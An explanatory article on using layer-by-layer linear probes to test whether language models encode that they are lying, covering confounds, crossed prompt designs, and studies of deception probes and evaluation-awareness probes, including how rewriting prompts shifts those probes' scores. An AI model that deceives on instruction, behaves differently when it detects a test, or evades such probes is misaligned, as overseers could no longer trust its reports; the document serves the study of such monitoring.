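# Layer-by-layer probing as a test of whether a language model can tell what it is doing

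## What the test asks

Layer-by-layer probing is a method for finding out what information a neural network holds at each layer. A researcher records the network's internal values at every layer, trains a separate small classifier on each layer's values, and compares how well the classifiers do. The method can test whether a language model that is lying on instruction or playing a role encodes the difference between doing that and speaking sincerely, and at which layer the difference appears. This test draws on several lines of research, but it has no settled name and is not an established standard.

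Suppose a user tells a model to answer falsely and then asks whether the sentence "Tokyo is in Japan" is true. The model says it is false. One classifier may correctly detect from the model's internal values that the statement is true, and another may correctly detect from the same values that the model is lying. Only the second result is about what the model is doing, and only the training labels distinguish the two classifiers. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) evaluates eight earlier classifiers of this family, whose labels come from different sources. One classifier learned from the truth values of simple factual statements. Another learned from the same statements placed after two opposing instructions, one of them to behave honestly. A third learned from whether the model had replied honestly or deceptively.

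The pairing matters because lying can disturb how the network encodes truth. Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Representations in Motion*, found such a disturbance from the middle layers onward in models instructed to lie. A *condition* is the situation the researcher puts the model in, such as an instruction to be honest or to lie. The *distinction* is the difference the researcher is looking for, here between lying and answering honestly. A *representational change* is a difference between conditions in how the network encodes the same content, such as the truth of the Tokyo sentence. The test is meant to show whether the distinction appears in the network and, if so, whether it appears before or after the representational change.

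### How information moves through the network

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a vector, which is a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In the transformer, the architecture used in nearly all frontier systems, each token position has a running vector called the *residual stream*, and every layer adds its output to that vector. An *activation* is the value of the residual stream at one layer and one token position, for one input.

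Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between positions: a position takes in a weighted mixture of what the residual stream holds at its own token and at earlier ones. A multi-layer perceptron (MLP) then transforms each position by itself. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, write the two steps for layer L in this way, leaving out a rescaling step for simplicity:

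h′(L) = h(L−1) + Attn(h(L−1))

h(L) = h′(L) + MLP(h′(L))

Here h(L) is the residual stream after layer L, and h′(L) is its value halfway through the layer. In the Tokyo case, the instruction to lie comes before the statement in the prompt, so only attention can carry information about it to the token "Japan".

A *probe* is a classifier that learns to predict a label from activations. A *linear probe* computes w·h + b, where h is the activation, w is a list of weights, one for each coordinate of h, and b is a constant. It predicts "lying" if the result is above zero and "honest" if it is below. A truth probe and a lie probe receive the same h and differ only in w and b. Neither alters the network, but two other techniques change its activations during a run. *Activation patching* replaces an activation in one run with the activation from another run to see how this affects the output. *Steering*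 adds a chosen vector to the activations to push the output towards some behaviour.

The order of layers is informative because each layer has access only to representations from lower layers, even though the model has already computed higher-level ones for earlier tokens (Fan, Lavril and colleagues, 2020, *Addressing Some Limitations of Transformers with Feedback Memory*). At the token "Japan", for example, layer 15 reads the stream as layer 14 left it at "Japan" and at every earlier token. Layer 14 read what layer 13 had left, and so on down to the token vectors. A distinction that first appears in the network at layer 28 therefore cannot guide a change at layer 15. This is also true at the next token, where layer 15 still reads only what layer 14 left there and at earlier positions. Layers 29 and above can read what layer 28 computed at "Japan".

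Information from higher layers can return to lower ones through the text the model writes. After the last layer, the model turns the final vector into probabilities for the next token, one token is chosen, and its vector enters the first layer. *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision* (2026) describes this as the only way information moves downward in a standard transformer. Lower layers therefore cannot use an intermediate result from a higher layer unless the emitted token encodes it. One token carries far less information than the thousands of numbers in the final vector, but the model can pass down more with each token it writes. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, make the same observation about reasoning models, which write long intermediate text before they answer. The timing test is therefore cleanest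 when it measures the prompt, before the model has emitted anything. Once a model has written "I will give the wrong answer", a distinction from layer 28 can reach layer 1 of the next token.

Some architectures break the restriction. In Fan and colleagues' Feedback Transformer, the lowest representation of a new token draws on the highest-level representations of past tokens. Korbak and colleagues point to models that reason in a continuous internal space without putting the steps into words. In either kind of model, a computation in a lower layer may not have happened before one in a higher layer, so the argument from timing would need another way to establish which came first.

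### Four possible results

Suppose the representational change begins at layer 15. A measurement's *onset* is the layer at which it first departs from its baseline. The onset of the distinction can fall in four places relative to layer 15, and the table shows what each would mean if the researcher could measure both onsets perfectly.

| Onset of the distinction | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| Before the change (say, layer 10) | The distinction was available to the layer that began the change, and could have guided it |
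| With the change (layer 15) | One step may have produced both; which depends on which remains open |
| After the change (say, layer 28) | The distinction had no part in starting the change and can at most register it, though it may still affect layers 29 and above |
| Absent at every layer | The network treats truth differently when it lies without encoding, anywhere, that it is lying |

An early onset shows at most that the information could have guided the change in how the model encodes truth. The information may be present in the residual stream at layer 10 while the components that alter the encoding of truth respond to something else.

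The tie at layer 15 is ambiguous because, within each layer, the MLP reads the stream after attention has added to it. Attention in layer 15 could bring the distinction to the token "Japan", and the MLP in the same layer could then act on it. A researcher who records one activation per layer would see both onsets at 15. Also recording h′, the stream between attention and the MLP, would show whether the distinction had arrived before the MLP ran.

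The two prompts differ only in their instructions, so the network cannot treat the same statement differently until some trace of that difference has reached it. The particular distinction under test can still appear later than the change in treatment. For example, the word "opposite" in an instruction might be enough to reverse the answer from layer 15 on, while a representation common to lying under many different wordings might form only at layer 28. The result of the test therefore depends on what the researcher counts as the distinction, which the researcher has to settle by choosing the situations before measuring anything.

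A linear probe can also find no difference at all between honesty and lying, even when the network's activations contain one. Suppose one coordinate of the residual stream holds +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones when the model is honest, and the reverse when it lies. If half the statements are true, the coordinate is +1 and −1 equally often in both conditions, so its value alone doesn't show whether the model is lying. If a second coordinate keeps a fixed copy of the truth value, the two together do show it, because their signs match when the model is honest and differ when it lies. A linear probe would still miss this, because no weighted sum of two coordinates can compute whether their signs match.

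### Earlier work on probing by layer

The practice of putting a linear classifier on every layer goes back to *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016). They worked with image classifiers and compared their probes to thermometers that measure temperature at many points at once. In ResNet-50, which sorts photographs into categories, probe error fell from 94 per cent after the first block of layers to 31 per cent after the sixteenth, dropping at almost every block.

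That improvement was puzzling because later layers cannot contain more information about the picture than earlier ones. This follows from the data processing inequality, a theorem that if Z depends on X only through Y, then Z carries at most as much information about X as Y does. Alain and Bengio's answer was that deeper layers put the information into a more convenient form. In their example, a person can recognize a lion in a photograph in time to run, but not in a file of raw hexadecimal code that encodes the photograph, even though the file may hold more information. A linear probe's accuracy therefore depends as much on how easy the information is to use as on whether it is present.

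In a transformer, the inequality holds for all token positions taken together, but a single position can gain information from one layer to the next because attention brings it in from other positions. For example, the instruction to lie is in the prompt from the start, but its effect at the token "Japan" can grow from zero over the first few layers.

In *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) used layer probing to study the order in which linguistic information becomes readable in BERT, an early transformer for analysing text. They trained probes for eight labelling tasks. Parts of speech became readable earliest, followed by phrase structure, grammatical dependencies, the roles that words play in an event, and finally coreference, which links expressions that refer to the same thing. Pavlick also co-wrote the 2026 study of instructed lying, which examines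 lying layer by layer in much the same way.

Two of Tenney and colleagues' findings bear on any claim about timing. First, the order of tasks across layers held on average but often failed for single sentences. Given "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", the probes on BERT at first labeled Toronto a city. The label changed to a sports team only after the probes had identified Toronto as the thing being "smoked". Second, the layer assigned to a task depended on the measure. When Tenney and colleagues measured how much each additional layer improved the score, the largest gains for many tasks came in layers 1 to 7 of the 24-layer model. When they trained a probe on all layers together, its weight was concentrated in layers 9 to 20. They attributed the early gains to easy examples that shallow statistics can resolve. They also warned that a probe's failure to find a pattern does not prove the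 pattern is absent.

### Four senses of "can tell"

The question of whether a model "can tell" that it is lying combines at least four questions, and evidence about one does not settle the others.

In the weakest sense, a model can tell what it is doing if the distinction is *decodable*, meaning that some probe recovers it from activations better than chance on examples held out from the probe's training. A distinction can be decodable even when the model's behaviour suggests otherwise. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) used rewards to train a model to report a secret bit correctly to an ally and falsely to a rival. After training, the model answered falsely on every rival trial in the evaluation. Linear probes on the final layer, trained on both kinds of trial, still ranked the rival trials perfectly by the bit's true value. Jayabahu presents this as a result about decodability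 and makes no claim about belief or use. The prompt stated the bit, so the probe may have read a retained copy of the input.

A stronger sense is that the distinction is *easily accessible*, meaning that a simple computation can pick it up. A lion is easy to pick out in a photograph but not in the image's hexadecimal code. Success with a linear probe is a rough sign of accessibility. Barez and colleagues describe a finer measure from Voita and Titov (2020), which scores a probe on both accuracy and complexity, so a property counts as more strongly encoded if a simpler probe can extract it. Accessibility matters for the lying test because the network's later layers must extract the distinction themselves to act on it, and they have only a few steps in which to do so.

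The model *uses* the distinction if its later computation depends on it. A probe cannot show this, because activations may carry information that no later layer uses. The researcher has to remove the distinction from the activations, or patch it in from another run, and see whether the model's behaviour changes.

Finally, the model may be able to *report* the distinction, meaning that it answers "Are you lying?" correctly both when it is lying and when it is not. A model could use the distinction at layer 12 to reverse its answer and still describe itself wrongly when asked. It could also describe itself correctly without relying on the computation that produced the lie, by rereading the words "answer falsely" in the prompt, as any outside reader could.

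In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) object to confusing such senses. They criticise research on AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that people did not intend, and compare it with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. In their account, those attempts failed because controls were loose and researchers were too ready to see human traits. One of their examples is "Language models often know when they are being evaluated", which reports that models shown transcripts of conversations could judge better than chance whether each came from an evaluation. Summerfield and colleagues reply that this confuses third-person discrimination with first-person subjective experience. A network that can sort photographs into indoor and outdoor scenes does not thereby know whether its own computer is indoors. They appeal to parsimony, the principle that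 nobody should attribute behaviour to a complex cognitive process if a simpler explanation is available.

The same objection applies to lying. A probe that separates the two conditions with perfect accuracy may show only that the network encodes an instruction in its input, as it would encode the same words in a novel. But the indoor-outdoor comparison also indicates what further evidence would count, because each of the four senses has its own test. Held-out accuracy tests for decodability, the simplicity of a successful probe for access, intervention for use, and questioning for report. The distinction in the lying test also concerns the model's own output in the current run, so a researcher can compare a run in which the model lies with one in which it reads about somebody else lying. If the probe responds alike to both, it has detected the topic of lying, and the more parsimonious explanation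 is preferable. A decodable distinction alone does not justify the conclusion that "the model knows that it is lying". None of the four senses involves a claim about subjective experience.

### A constructed example

A hypothetical experiment with made-up numbers illustrates the arithmetic of the test. The model has 32 layers and a residual stream of width 4,096, so each activation is a list of that many numbers. *Falsehood and Impossibility Are Different Directions in an AI's Representation of Language* (2026) reports that a real model, Gemma 3 4B, has 34 layers and a width of 2,560. That study ran 85 prompts and kept the activation at the last token of each, for every layer and for the token vectors that enter the first layer, about 7.6 million numbers in all.

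The invented experiment uses 400 short factual statements in 40 topics of 10, with five true and five false statements in each topic. "Tokyo is in Japan" belongs to a topic on cities. The model sees each statement twice, once after an instruction to answer honestly and once after an instruction to lie. The researcher keeps the activation at the last token of the prompt, just before the model begins its answer. This gives 800 activations per layer:

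| | True statement | False statement |
|---|---|---|
| Honest instruction | 200 | 200 |
| Lying instruction | 200 | 200 |

A truth probe learns to separate the columns, and a lie probe learns to separate the rows. The four cells are equal in size, so knowing the row doesn't help predict the column. The model should answer "true" to true statements in the honest row and to false statements in the lying row, so neither the row nor the column alone predicts the answer it should give. Within the honest row, a statement's truth and the answer the model should give coincide on all 400 activations. A truth probe trained only on that row might have learned either one. Jayabahu calls this ambiguity "perfect aliasing".

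A linear probe at one layer has 4,097 adjustable numbers (4,096 weights and a constant) and at most 800 examples from which to learn them. With that much freedom it can generally fit any labels, even random ones, so only its accuracy on examples kept out of training counts as evidence. The researcher keeps out whole topics at a time, so that a probe cannot succeed on "Tokyo is in Japan" merely because it was trained on "Kyoto is in Japan".

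## Choosing the situations to compare

Keeping whole topics out of training stops a lie probe from memorising statements, but the probe can still learn the wording of the instruction. If every prompt in one set contains the word "lie" and every prompt in the other contains "honest", a probe can score 100 per cent by detecting traces of those words, even on a model that ignored the instruction. A probe can use any feature that correlates with the labels in its training data, so the choice of prompts determines which explanations of its success can be ruled out.

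Jayabahu ran a control that replaced the model's own replies with responses that gave no value for the secret bit, so none of them could be a lie. Probes on the activations over these responses still separated the honest instructions from the deceptive ones.

### Crossing the condition with truth

The constructed example already follows the basic design, which crosses the condition with the truth of the statement:

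| Instruction | Statement | True? | Lying? | Prescribed answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Be honest | Tokyo is in Japan | yes | no | "true" |
| Be honest | Tokyo is in Peru | no | no | "false" |
| Lie | Tokyo is in Japan | yes | yes | "false" |
| Lie | Tokyo is in Peru | no | yes | "true" |

With all four cells filled, none of the three labels predicts another. Leaving cells out brings labels together:

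| Missing cells | What coincides in the cells that remain |
|---|---|
| Both lying cells | The truth and the prescribed answer |
| Both honest cells | The truth and the opposite of the prescribed answer |
| Both false statements | Lying and answering "false" |
| Both true statements | Lying and answering "true" |
| Only the lie about a false statement | No two labels, but a statement is true whenever the model should lie or should answer "true" |

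A researcher who uses only true statements cannot distinguish a probe that detects lying from one that detects an upcoming "false". If one of the four cells is missing, a linear probe can still get the right result from a weighted sum of the other two labels. Including all four prevents this, because no weighted sum of those labels gives the right result in every cell.

Jayabahu's game shows how large the effect of a missing cell can be. The usual score for such probes is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. A score of 0.5 is guessing, 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is a perfectly reversed one. At the final layer, a truth probe trained only on trials with the ally had an AUROC of 0.006 on trials with the rival. On rival trials the prescribed answer is always the opposite of the truth, so the same probe must have an AUROC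 of 0.994 for the prescribed answer, whatever the network does. The low score therefore doesn't show that the model had stopped representing the truth. A probe trained on both kinds of trial ranked the rival trials perfectly, but it also had about twice as many training examples. Jayabahu did not run a comparison with equal numbers, so separating the labels may not explain the whole gain.

The word or letter the model prints is another label to separate. In Jayabahu's main task, each prompt newly assigns two letters to the two possible values, so the correct letter does not reveal the correct answer.

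### Two labels that come apart across rules

A researcher can also leave cells out of training on purpose and use them as the test. Li and Webb (2026) did this in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* with a 12-layer transformer they trained from scratch to complete patterns. A prompt gives one example of a rule and then two tokens to complete. After "cup pen cup", which follows the rule ABA, the model should continue "dog car" with "dog". After "cup pen pen", which follows ABB, it should continue with "car".

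For the probing test, every query used the same two tokens, in either order. The probe learned whether a given one of them, say "dog", was the correct answer. Under ABA, "dog" is correct exactly when it plays role A, so the probe could learn either the role or the answer. Under ABB, "dog" is correct when it plays role B. Li and Webb trained probes on 400 trials of one rule, tested them on the other, and averaged over the two directions:

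| Layer | 0–4 | 5 | 6 | 7–11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test trials on which the probe follows the role | 100% | 71% | 27% | 0% |
| Test trials on which it follows the correct answer | 0% | 29% | 73% | 100% |

The two rows mirror each other because the role and answer labels are opposites on the untrained rule. Every prediction that is wrong about the role is therefore right about the answer. This means the experiment yields only one curve, which shows what the probe's direction follows at each layer. A probe trained on both rules might still find the role from layer 7 onward, so the curve does not show that the role has become unreadable there.

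A probe in Li and Webb's experiment could score 100 per cent in layers 0 to 4 by recognising the token at its own position. They probed the last token of the query, and because only two tokens were possible, that token determines which one plays role A. If the last token is "car", then "dog" came first. Li and Webb take the early result as evidence that the first layers represent the role abstractly, but their prompts also allow this simpler explanation.

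The same test applies to lying. The instruction serves as the rule, truth replaces the role, and the prescribed answer replaces the correct token. Jayabahu's probes trained on ally trials change across layers in a similar way. In the models where they end up reversed, they rank rival trials correctly by truth at earlier layers. The change is not always smooth. In one version of Llama-3.1-8B, the AUROC was 0.000 at layers 18 to 21 and 0.056 at layer 32.

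### Contrasts that remove more cues

Filling the four cells separates lying from truth and from the answer, but lying still coincides with the instruction to lie. The simplest remedy is to word the instruction in many ways and keep some wordings out of training. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) used 23 pairs of honest and dishonest system prompts built around types of deception, such as bluffing and partial truth, including seven control pairs without deception. Another 34 pairs varied the phrasing, for instance by describing the model's identity or role. If a probe succeeds on an unseen wording, it doesn't depend on one particular word, but it may still be detecting the request for dishonesty that all the wordings share.

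Changing the whole dataset is a harder test. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (Mahadik and Skapars, 2026) describes probes trained on each of five deception datasets and tested on the others. Transfer was uneven, but it improved for most pairs of datasets when Mahadik and Skapars first reduced the activations to three directions, which they obtained by having the model answer as honest and deceptive characters. They take this as a sign that ordinary probes pick up features peculiar to one dataset.

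A researcher can separate lying from being told to lie by giving the model the same instruction to lie in every run, then comparing runs in which it lies with runs in which it fails to. Yang and colleagues use a contrast of this kind. The instruction can't explain a difference between the two groups, but the statements might, since the model may fail on harder ones. If the researcher also keeps the statement the same, the prompts are identical, so the activations before the answer are identical too and no probe can separate them. A difference can appear only after the model has begun to write.

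Another way is to keep the wording of the answer the same and change whether it is true. *Telling FIBS* (2026) gives an example with Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, which chose option C in all ten samples without a hint. In one run the prompt hinted at C and the model answered C, and in another it hinted at D and the model argued for D. Both times, the model mentioned the hint in its reasoning but not in its visible answer. The researchers then asked a follow-up question and supplied the answer "Yes.", which was true in the first run and a lie in the second. The word "Yes" can't explain a difference in probe scores between the runs, but the earlier arguments for C and D might. One of the probes removes much of the effect of the rest of the conversation by subtracting the score that the same conversation gets with "No." in place of "Yes." The example is also limited because the model did not choose to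 write "Yes".

A researcher can compare deliberate falsehoods with honest mistakes, for instance by using questions that the model answers falsely on instruction and questions that it gets wrong when trying to answer correctly. Both sets of answers are false, so a probe that detects only falsehood can't distinguish them. But models make mistakes on hard questions and can lie about easy ones, so a probe that does distinguish them may be measuring uncertainty. The researcher also needs evidence of what the model would otherwise have said, such as the ten samples without a hint.

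A model can state a falsehood without lying or being mistaken. *Position* (2026), a critique of the evidence in research on misaligned models, tested deception probes by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues on sarcasm, a game of giving only wrong answers, and characters such as a medieval peasant who could not know the truth. In other prompts, the model repeated a deceptive line as an actor rehearsing a scene, or translated it. The probes often classified these harmless cases as deception. If a lie probe's training data contain no such cases, it may have learned to detect falsehood or talk of deception in general, rather than lying specifically.

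Role play can be compared with a story that has the same content. In one prompt the model answers as a dishonest merchant, and in the other it continues a story about one who gives the same answer. Since the topic and most of the words are the same, a probe that separates the two must be detecting more than the subject of dishonesty. It could still be detecting the form, because a role comes with "you are" and a story with "he said". Writing some of the stories in the first person, and some of the roles as third-person descriptions, keeps the probe from relying on this difference.

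It also helps to know how a difference in wording alone appears across the layers. Shou and Guan (2026), in *Mechanistic Decoding of Cognitive Constructs in Large Language Models*, studied how eight models represent jealousy, using short scenes that vary whether a rival does better and whether the narrator cares about the activity. They also varied the weekday (Tuesday or Thursday) as a placebo, and it had almost no weight in predicting the models' internal jealousy score. A study of lying could add a weekday to its prompts and plot how well a probe can read it at each layer.

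Shou and Guan put both scenes of each matched pair in the same set, either training or test, so no probe was tested on a scene after training on its counterpart. For some factors, accuracy peaked in very early layers, but the probes from those layers did badly on later ones. Shou and Guan suggest that the early probes relied on surface cues such as sentence length. That is plausible, but the poor transfer does not establish it, since a network can represent the same information along different directions in different layers.

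### Which token to read

The researcher must also choose the token at which to record activations, and this choice limits what a probe can find. At the end of the instruction, the model has not yet processed the statement, so the activations can encode that it has been told to lie, but not whether "Tokyo is in Japan" is true or what the answer should be. A probe that succeeds at this token has therefore detected only information about the instruction.

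At the last token before the answer, the model can combine the instruction with the statement. It also prepares its next word there, so the later layers may encode the answer so strongly that it dominates other information. The layer at which the truth becomes readable there depends on how much work the model has to do. In Jayabahu's game, a probe could read a secret bit by layer 4 of Gemma-2-9B when the prompt stated the bit outright. When the model had to work the bit out by comparing the lengths of two queues, the probe stayed at chance through layer 16 and reached 1.000 only later. Jayabahu sampled some of those layers eight apart, which is too coarse to identify where the bit first became readable.

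Once the model has answered, its answer is part of the input. A probe on the answer token can therefore use both the truth of the statement and what the model said about it, so it can detect a completed lie. But the argument from timing is weaker because the model has already begun to write.

Some researchers read the activations even later, during the model's reply to a question about its answer. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* describes a training set in which the model answers a question about a city's location and is then asked "Did you lie?". The answer either repeats or contradicts information in the system prompt, and the system prompt alone does not predict the label. *Did you lie?* (2026) tested three wordings of such a follow-up. Median balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two classes, was 0.82 for the wording about lying and 0.79 for those about honesty or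 truthfulness, but the ranking varied between models. This method can show that the information is available when the model is asked for it, but the question itself may lead the model to work out a distinction that it had not encoded while lying.

Averaging activations over many tokens avoids having to choose one, but it obscures the timing by mixing activations from before and after the crucial word. Mahadik and Skapars averaged over the whole output. Their preliminary experiments suggest that probes using the last token can transfer better between datasets, though they have not compared the options systematically. Choosing a token by counting back from the end of the prompt is also unreliable across models. Jayabahu points out that the markers that open the model's turn take up more tokens in Llama than in Gemma, so the third token from the end is of a different kind in each.

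### Sorting tests from deployment

Probes for *evaluation awareness*, which classify whether a prompt comes from a test of the model or from deployment (ordinary use), face the same confounds on a larger scale. Tests tend to have multiple-choice options and a fixed layout, while users write casually, so a probe can classify prompts correctly from their format alone, without detecting anything about their purpose.

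Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, built such probes for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They made six training sets of contrasting examples. In one pair, both prompts ask whether the model is aware of being evaluated, and only the answer differs ("Yes" or "No"). For each training set and each of the 80 layers, they subtracted the average activation on the deployment examples from the average on the test examples. They used the resulting direction as the probe and scored each prompt by its average projection onto that direction across all tokens.

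Nguyen and colleagues chose a probe from layer 23 for further work. It had an AUROC of 0.816 on questions from the Situational Awareness Dataset, a benchmark of what models can tell about their own circumstances. Random directions reached 0.517, a classifier using prompt length 0.584, and one counting special characters 0.598. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the probe detects meaningful features of evaluation. Its score is probably somewhat optimistic, because they picked the best layer on the same questions. Length and punctuation can't fully explain the result, but other features of the layout might. They also found that the probe gave test-like scores to users' mathematics questions when these resembled benchmark problems.

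The best probes came from layers 23 and 24, while one from layer 71 reached only 0.642. Nguyen and colleagues take this as evidence that the distinction is clearest in the earlier layers. But each of these probes was the best for its own training set, so the gap may reflect differences in the data as well as in depth.

Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, tested format against purpose with a crossed design in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Standard benchmarks supplied the tests in benchmark format, and the opening lines of dialogues from another dataset, MuTual, served as casual tests. The casual deployment prompts came from ShareGPT, a collection of user conversations. A language model rewrote some of these as benchmark questions to fill the fourth cell. Devbunova matched the lengths of the benchmark tests and the casual user prompts, whose medians had been 248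 and 113 characters. The table gives the share of prompts in each cell that a layer-24 probe classified as tests:

| Training data | Test, benchmark format | Test, casual | Deployment, casual | Deployment, benchmark format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark tests and casual deployment only | 98.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94.5% |
| All four cells | 98.5% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 7.2% |

The probe with two training cells classified almost every prompt by its format. Rewriting the user prompts in an academic tone, without the benchmark layout, barely changed the results, so the probe was using the layout rather than formal language.

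Devbunova concludes that the probe with four training cells learned the context itself, but it could instead have learned to tell the datasets apart, because both deployment cells come from ShareGPT and both test cells come from other datasets. The opening line of a MuTual dialogue contains little to show that a test is under way, so a probe that classifies such lines as tests every time may have learned what MuTual looks like. The results were also nearly the same at every layer reported, from 8 to 31, so there is no onset to find in that range.

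Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, asked open models to judge whether Devbunova's prompts came from a test. The best AUROC was 0.622, and several models that had done well on ordinary transcripts fell to about chance. Probes seemed more robust than the models' own answers in a separate experiment on rewritten questions from the Situational Awareness Dataset. Probes trained on the original wording kept an AUROC of at least 0.98, while the accuracy of Gemma-2-9B's answers fell from 0.575 to 0.338. But a paraphrase can preserve much of what makes a dataset recognisable, so this is weaker evidence than success on a crossed design would be. In an exploratory analysis of a smaller Gemma model, many of the features that differed most between the two kinds of prompt concerned formatting.

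Rewriting prompts can also change the scores from Nguyen and colleagues' probe. Xiong, Bhargava and colleagues (2025), in *Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate*, had a language model turn 371 role-play prompts into shorter, conversational ones with the same content. The share that the probe classified as deployment rose from 14.8 to 26.4 per cent. This shows that the probe is somewhat sensitive to style, but the size of the rise means little because Xiong and colleagues made five rewrites of each prompt and kept the one with the highest probe score.

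Matching the prompts before training is a more direct solution. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) used 16 pairs of prompts that share a task, match in style, length and topic, and differ only in wording that indicates a test or ordinary use. This rules out layout as an explanation, but the probe could still be detecting the indicative words, such as an explicit mention of a benchmark, just as it could be detecting "lie" and "honest" in the simplest test of lying.

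### Baselines from the words alone

Every study of this kind should report how well the labels can be predicted without using the network's layers. One baseline is a classifier that receives only the words of the prompt, for example as word counts. It should use the same training and test split as the probe. If it reaches 98 per cent and the probe reaches 99, the probe has added almost nothing. If it falls to chance on unseen wordings while the probe stays at 90 per cent, shared vocabulary does not explain the probe's accuracy, although the probe may still be detecting the meaning of the instruction.

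The other baseline is a probe on the input embeddings, the token vectors that enter the first layer. In the constructed example, every prompt can end with the same token, so the embedding at that position is identical in both conditions and the probe must score at chance. Success at a later layer would then seem to result from the model's computation, even if the word "lie" appeared earlier in the prompt. The researcher should also train a probe on the average of all the embeddings in the prompt, which contains traces of every word but loses most of their order.

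## Measuring how a representation changes from layer to layer

After choosing the prompts, the researcher can draw the *change curve*, which plots the size of the representational change against layer. To do this for truth, the researcher trains a truth probe on the honest prompts at each layer, then applies it without retraining to the prompts that tell the model to lie. If the model encodes "Tokyo is in Japan" the same way under both instructions, the probe should do as well on the lying prompts as on held-out honest ones. The gap between the two scores is one measure of the change at that layer.

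A *transferred probe* is trained in one condition and applied unchanged in another. It can fail because the network no longer encodes truth or because it encodes truth along a different direction. A *retrained probe*, trained from scratch on activations from the test condition, helps separate these causes. If the transferred probe fails and the retrained one succeeds, truth is still readable, but the network encodes it differently. If both fail, no linear probe of this kind can read truth. The comparison is fair only if the researcher trains both probes on the same number of examples and tests them on the same held-out topics.

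Two other measures describe the change geometrically. The weights w of a truth probe define a direction in activation space. The *cosine* between the honest and lying directions is the dot product of their weight vectors divided by the product of the vectors' lengths. It is 1 if the directions point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite.

The *margin score* comes from Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*. They give the model each question twice, once with the right answer and once with the wrong one, and add up the differences between the probe's scores:

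margin = Σ [φ(q, right answer) − φ(q, wrong answer)]

Here φ is the probe's output w·h + b, and the sum runs over all questions q. The constant b appears in both terms and cancels, as does anything the condition adds equally to both activations. A study of statements can instead pair "Tokyo is in Japan" with "Tokyo is in Peru". The margin grows with the number of questions and the scale of the probe's weights, so a researcher comparing layers should divide it by the honest margin at the same layer. A value of 1 then means no change, 0 means no separation and −1 means a complete reversal.

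### A worked example in two dimensions

Suppose the residual stream has only two coordinates. In the honest condition, true statements cluster around (1, 0) and false ones around (−1, 0), with a standard deviation of 0.5 in each coordinate. The honest truth direction is (1, 0), so the honest probe uses only the first coordinate. In the lying condition, true statements cluster around (0.95, 0.31) at the first of three successive depths, around (0.05, 1.0) at the second and around (−0.90, 0.44) at the third. At each depth, false statements cluster around the opposite point.

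The table also includes two cases for comparison. In one, the instruction to lie adds (−3, 0) to every activation, and in the other, true and false statements end up at the same point.

| Lying condition | Transferred probe, accuracy | Transferred probe, AUROC | Retrained probe, accuracy | Cosine | Margin per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First depth: (0.95, 0.31) | 97% | 1.00 | 98% | 0.95 | 1.9 |
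| Second depth: (0.05, 1.0) | 54% | 0.56 | 98% | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| Third depth: (−0.90, 0.44) | 4% | 0.01 | 98% | −0.90 | −1.8 |
| Shift of offset by (−3, 0) | 50% | 1.00 | 98% | 1.00 | 2.0 |
| Loss | 50% | 0.50 | 50% | none | 0 |

At the three depths, the truth direction has turned by 18, 87 and 154 degrees. The transferred probe is accurate at the first depth, near chance at the second and almost always wrong at the third, while the retrained probe stays 98 per cent accurate because the two clusters remain equally far apart. A researcher with only the transferred probe would conclude that the network did not represent truth at the second depth. At the third depth, the transferred probe is *inverted*, which *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) defines as having an AUROC below 0.5. It still separates true from false, and reversing its predictions would make it 96 per cent accurate.

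The shift in offset also lowers the transferred probe's accuracy to 50 per cent. True statements now lie at (−2, 0) and false ones at (−4, 0), so the probe labels them all false. But it still ranks every true statement above nearly every false one, so the AUROC and the margin do not change. Accuracy alone is therefore a poor basis for a change curve.

In a real model the cosine is harder to interpret. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine within a few hundredths of 0, so a value of 0.3 is much larger than chance would produce. But two accurate probes for the same property can have a cosine well below 1 if the network encodes the property redundantly and each probe relies on different coordinates. To estimate what cosine to expect without rotation, the researcher can train two probes on separate halves of the honest data. If their cosine is only 0.6, a cosine of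 0.55 between the honest and lying probes is no evidence of rotation.

A low cosine also means little at layers where a probe cannot yet read truth. In *How Context Shapes Truth*, Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026) computed a truth direction for each statement by subtracting the activation before a false completion from the activation before a true one. They compared the directions computed with and without a relevant passage in the prompt, in four models of 3 to 12 billion parameters. The two directions were nearly at right angles in the early layers and converged in the middle layers, after which the angle between them either levelled off or grew again. In Llama-3.1-8B, they began to converge at about layer 9 and were closest near layer 15. The probes were usually poor in the early layers, so the directions were probably nearly at right angles there because the model had no truth direction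 yet, rather than because the passage rotated one. A change curve should therefore start at the first layer where the honest probe works.

### Whether the truth or the answer has changed

*Localizing Lying in Llama* (2023) applied these measures to instructed lying, training truth probes under honest and lying system prompts and testing each probe under both. The probes used attention outputs at the last token rather than the whole residual stream. In the early and middle layers, a fair number of probes reached up to 90 per cent accuracy under the other prompt, and the honest and lying directions were nearly parallel. After about layer 23, accuracy under the other prompt fell as low as 10 per cent for many probes, and the directions became nearly opposite. Yang and colleagues also measured rotation in models instructed to lie.

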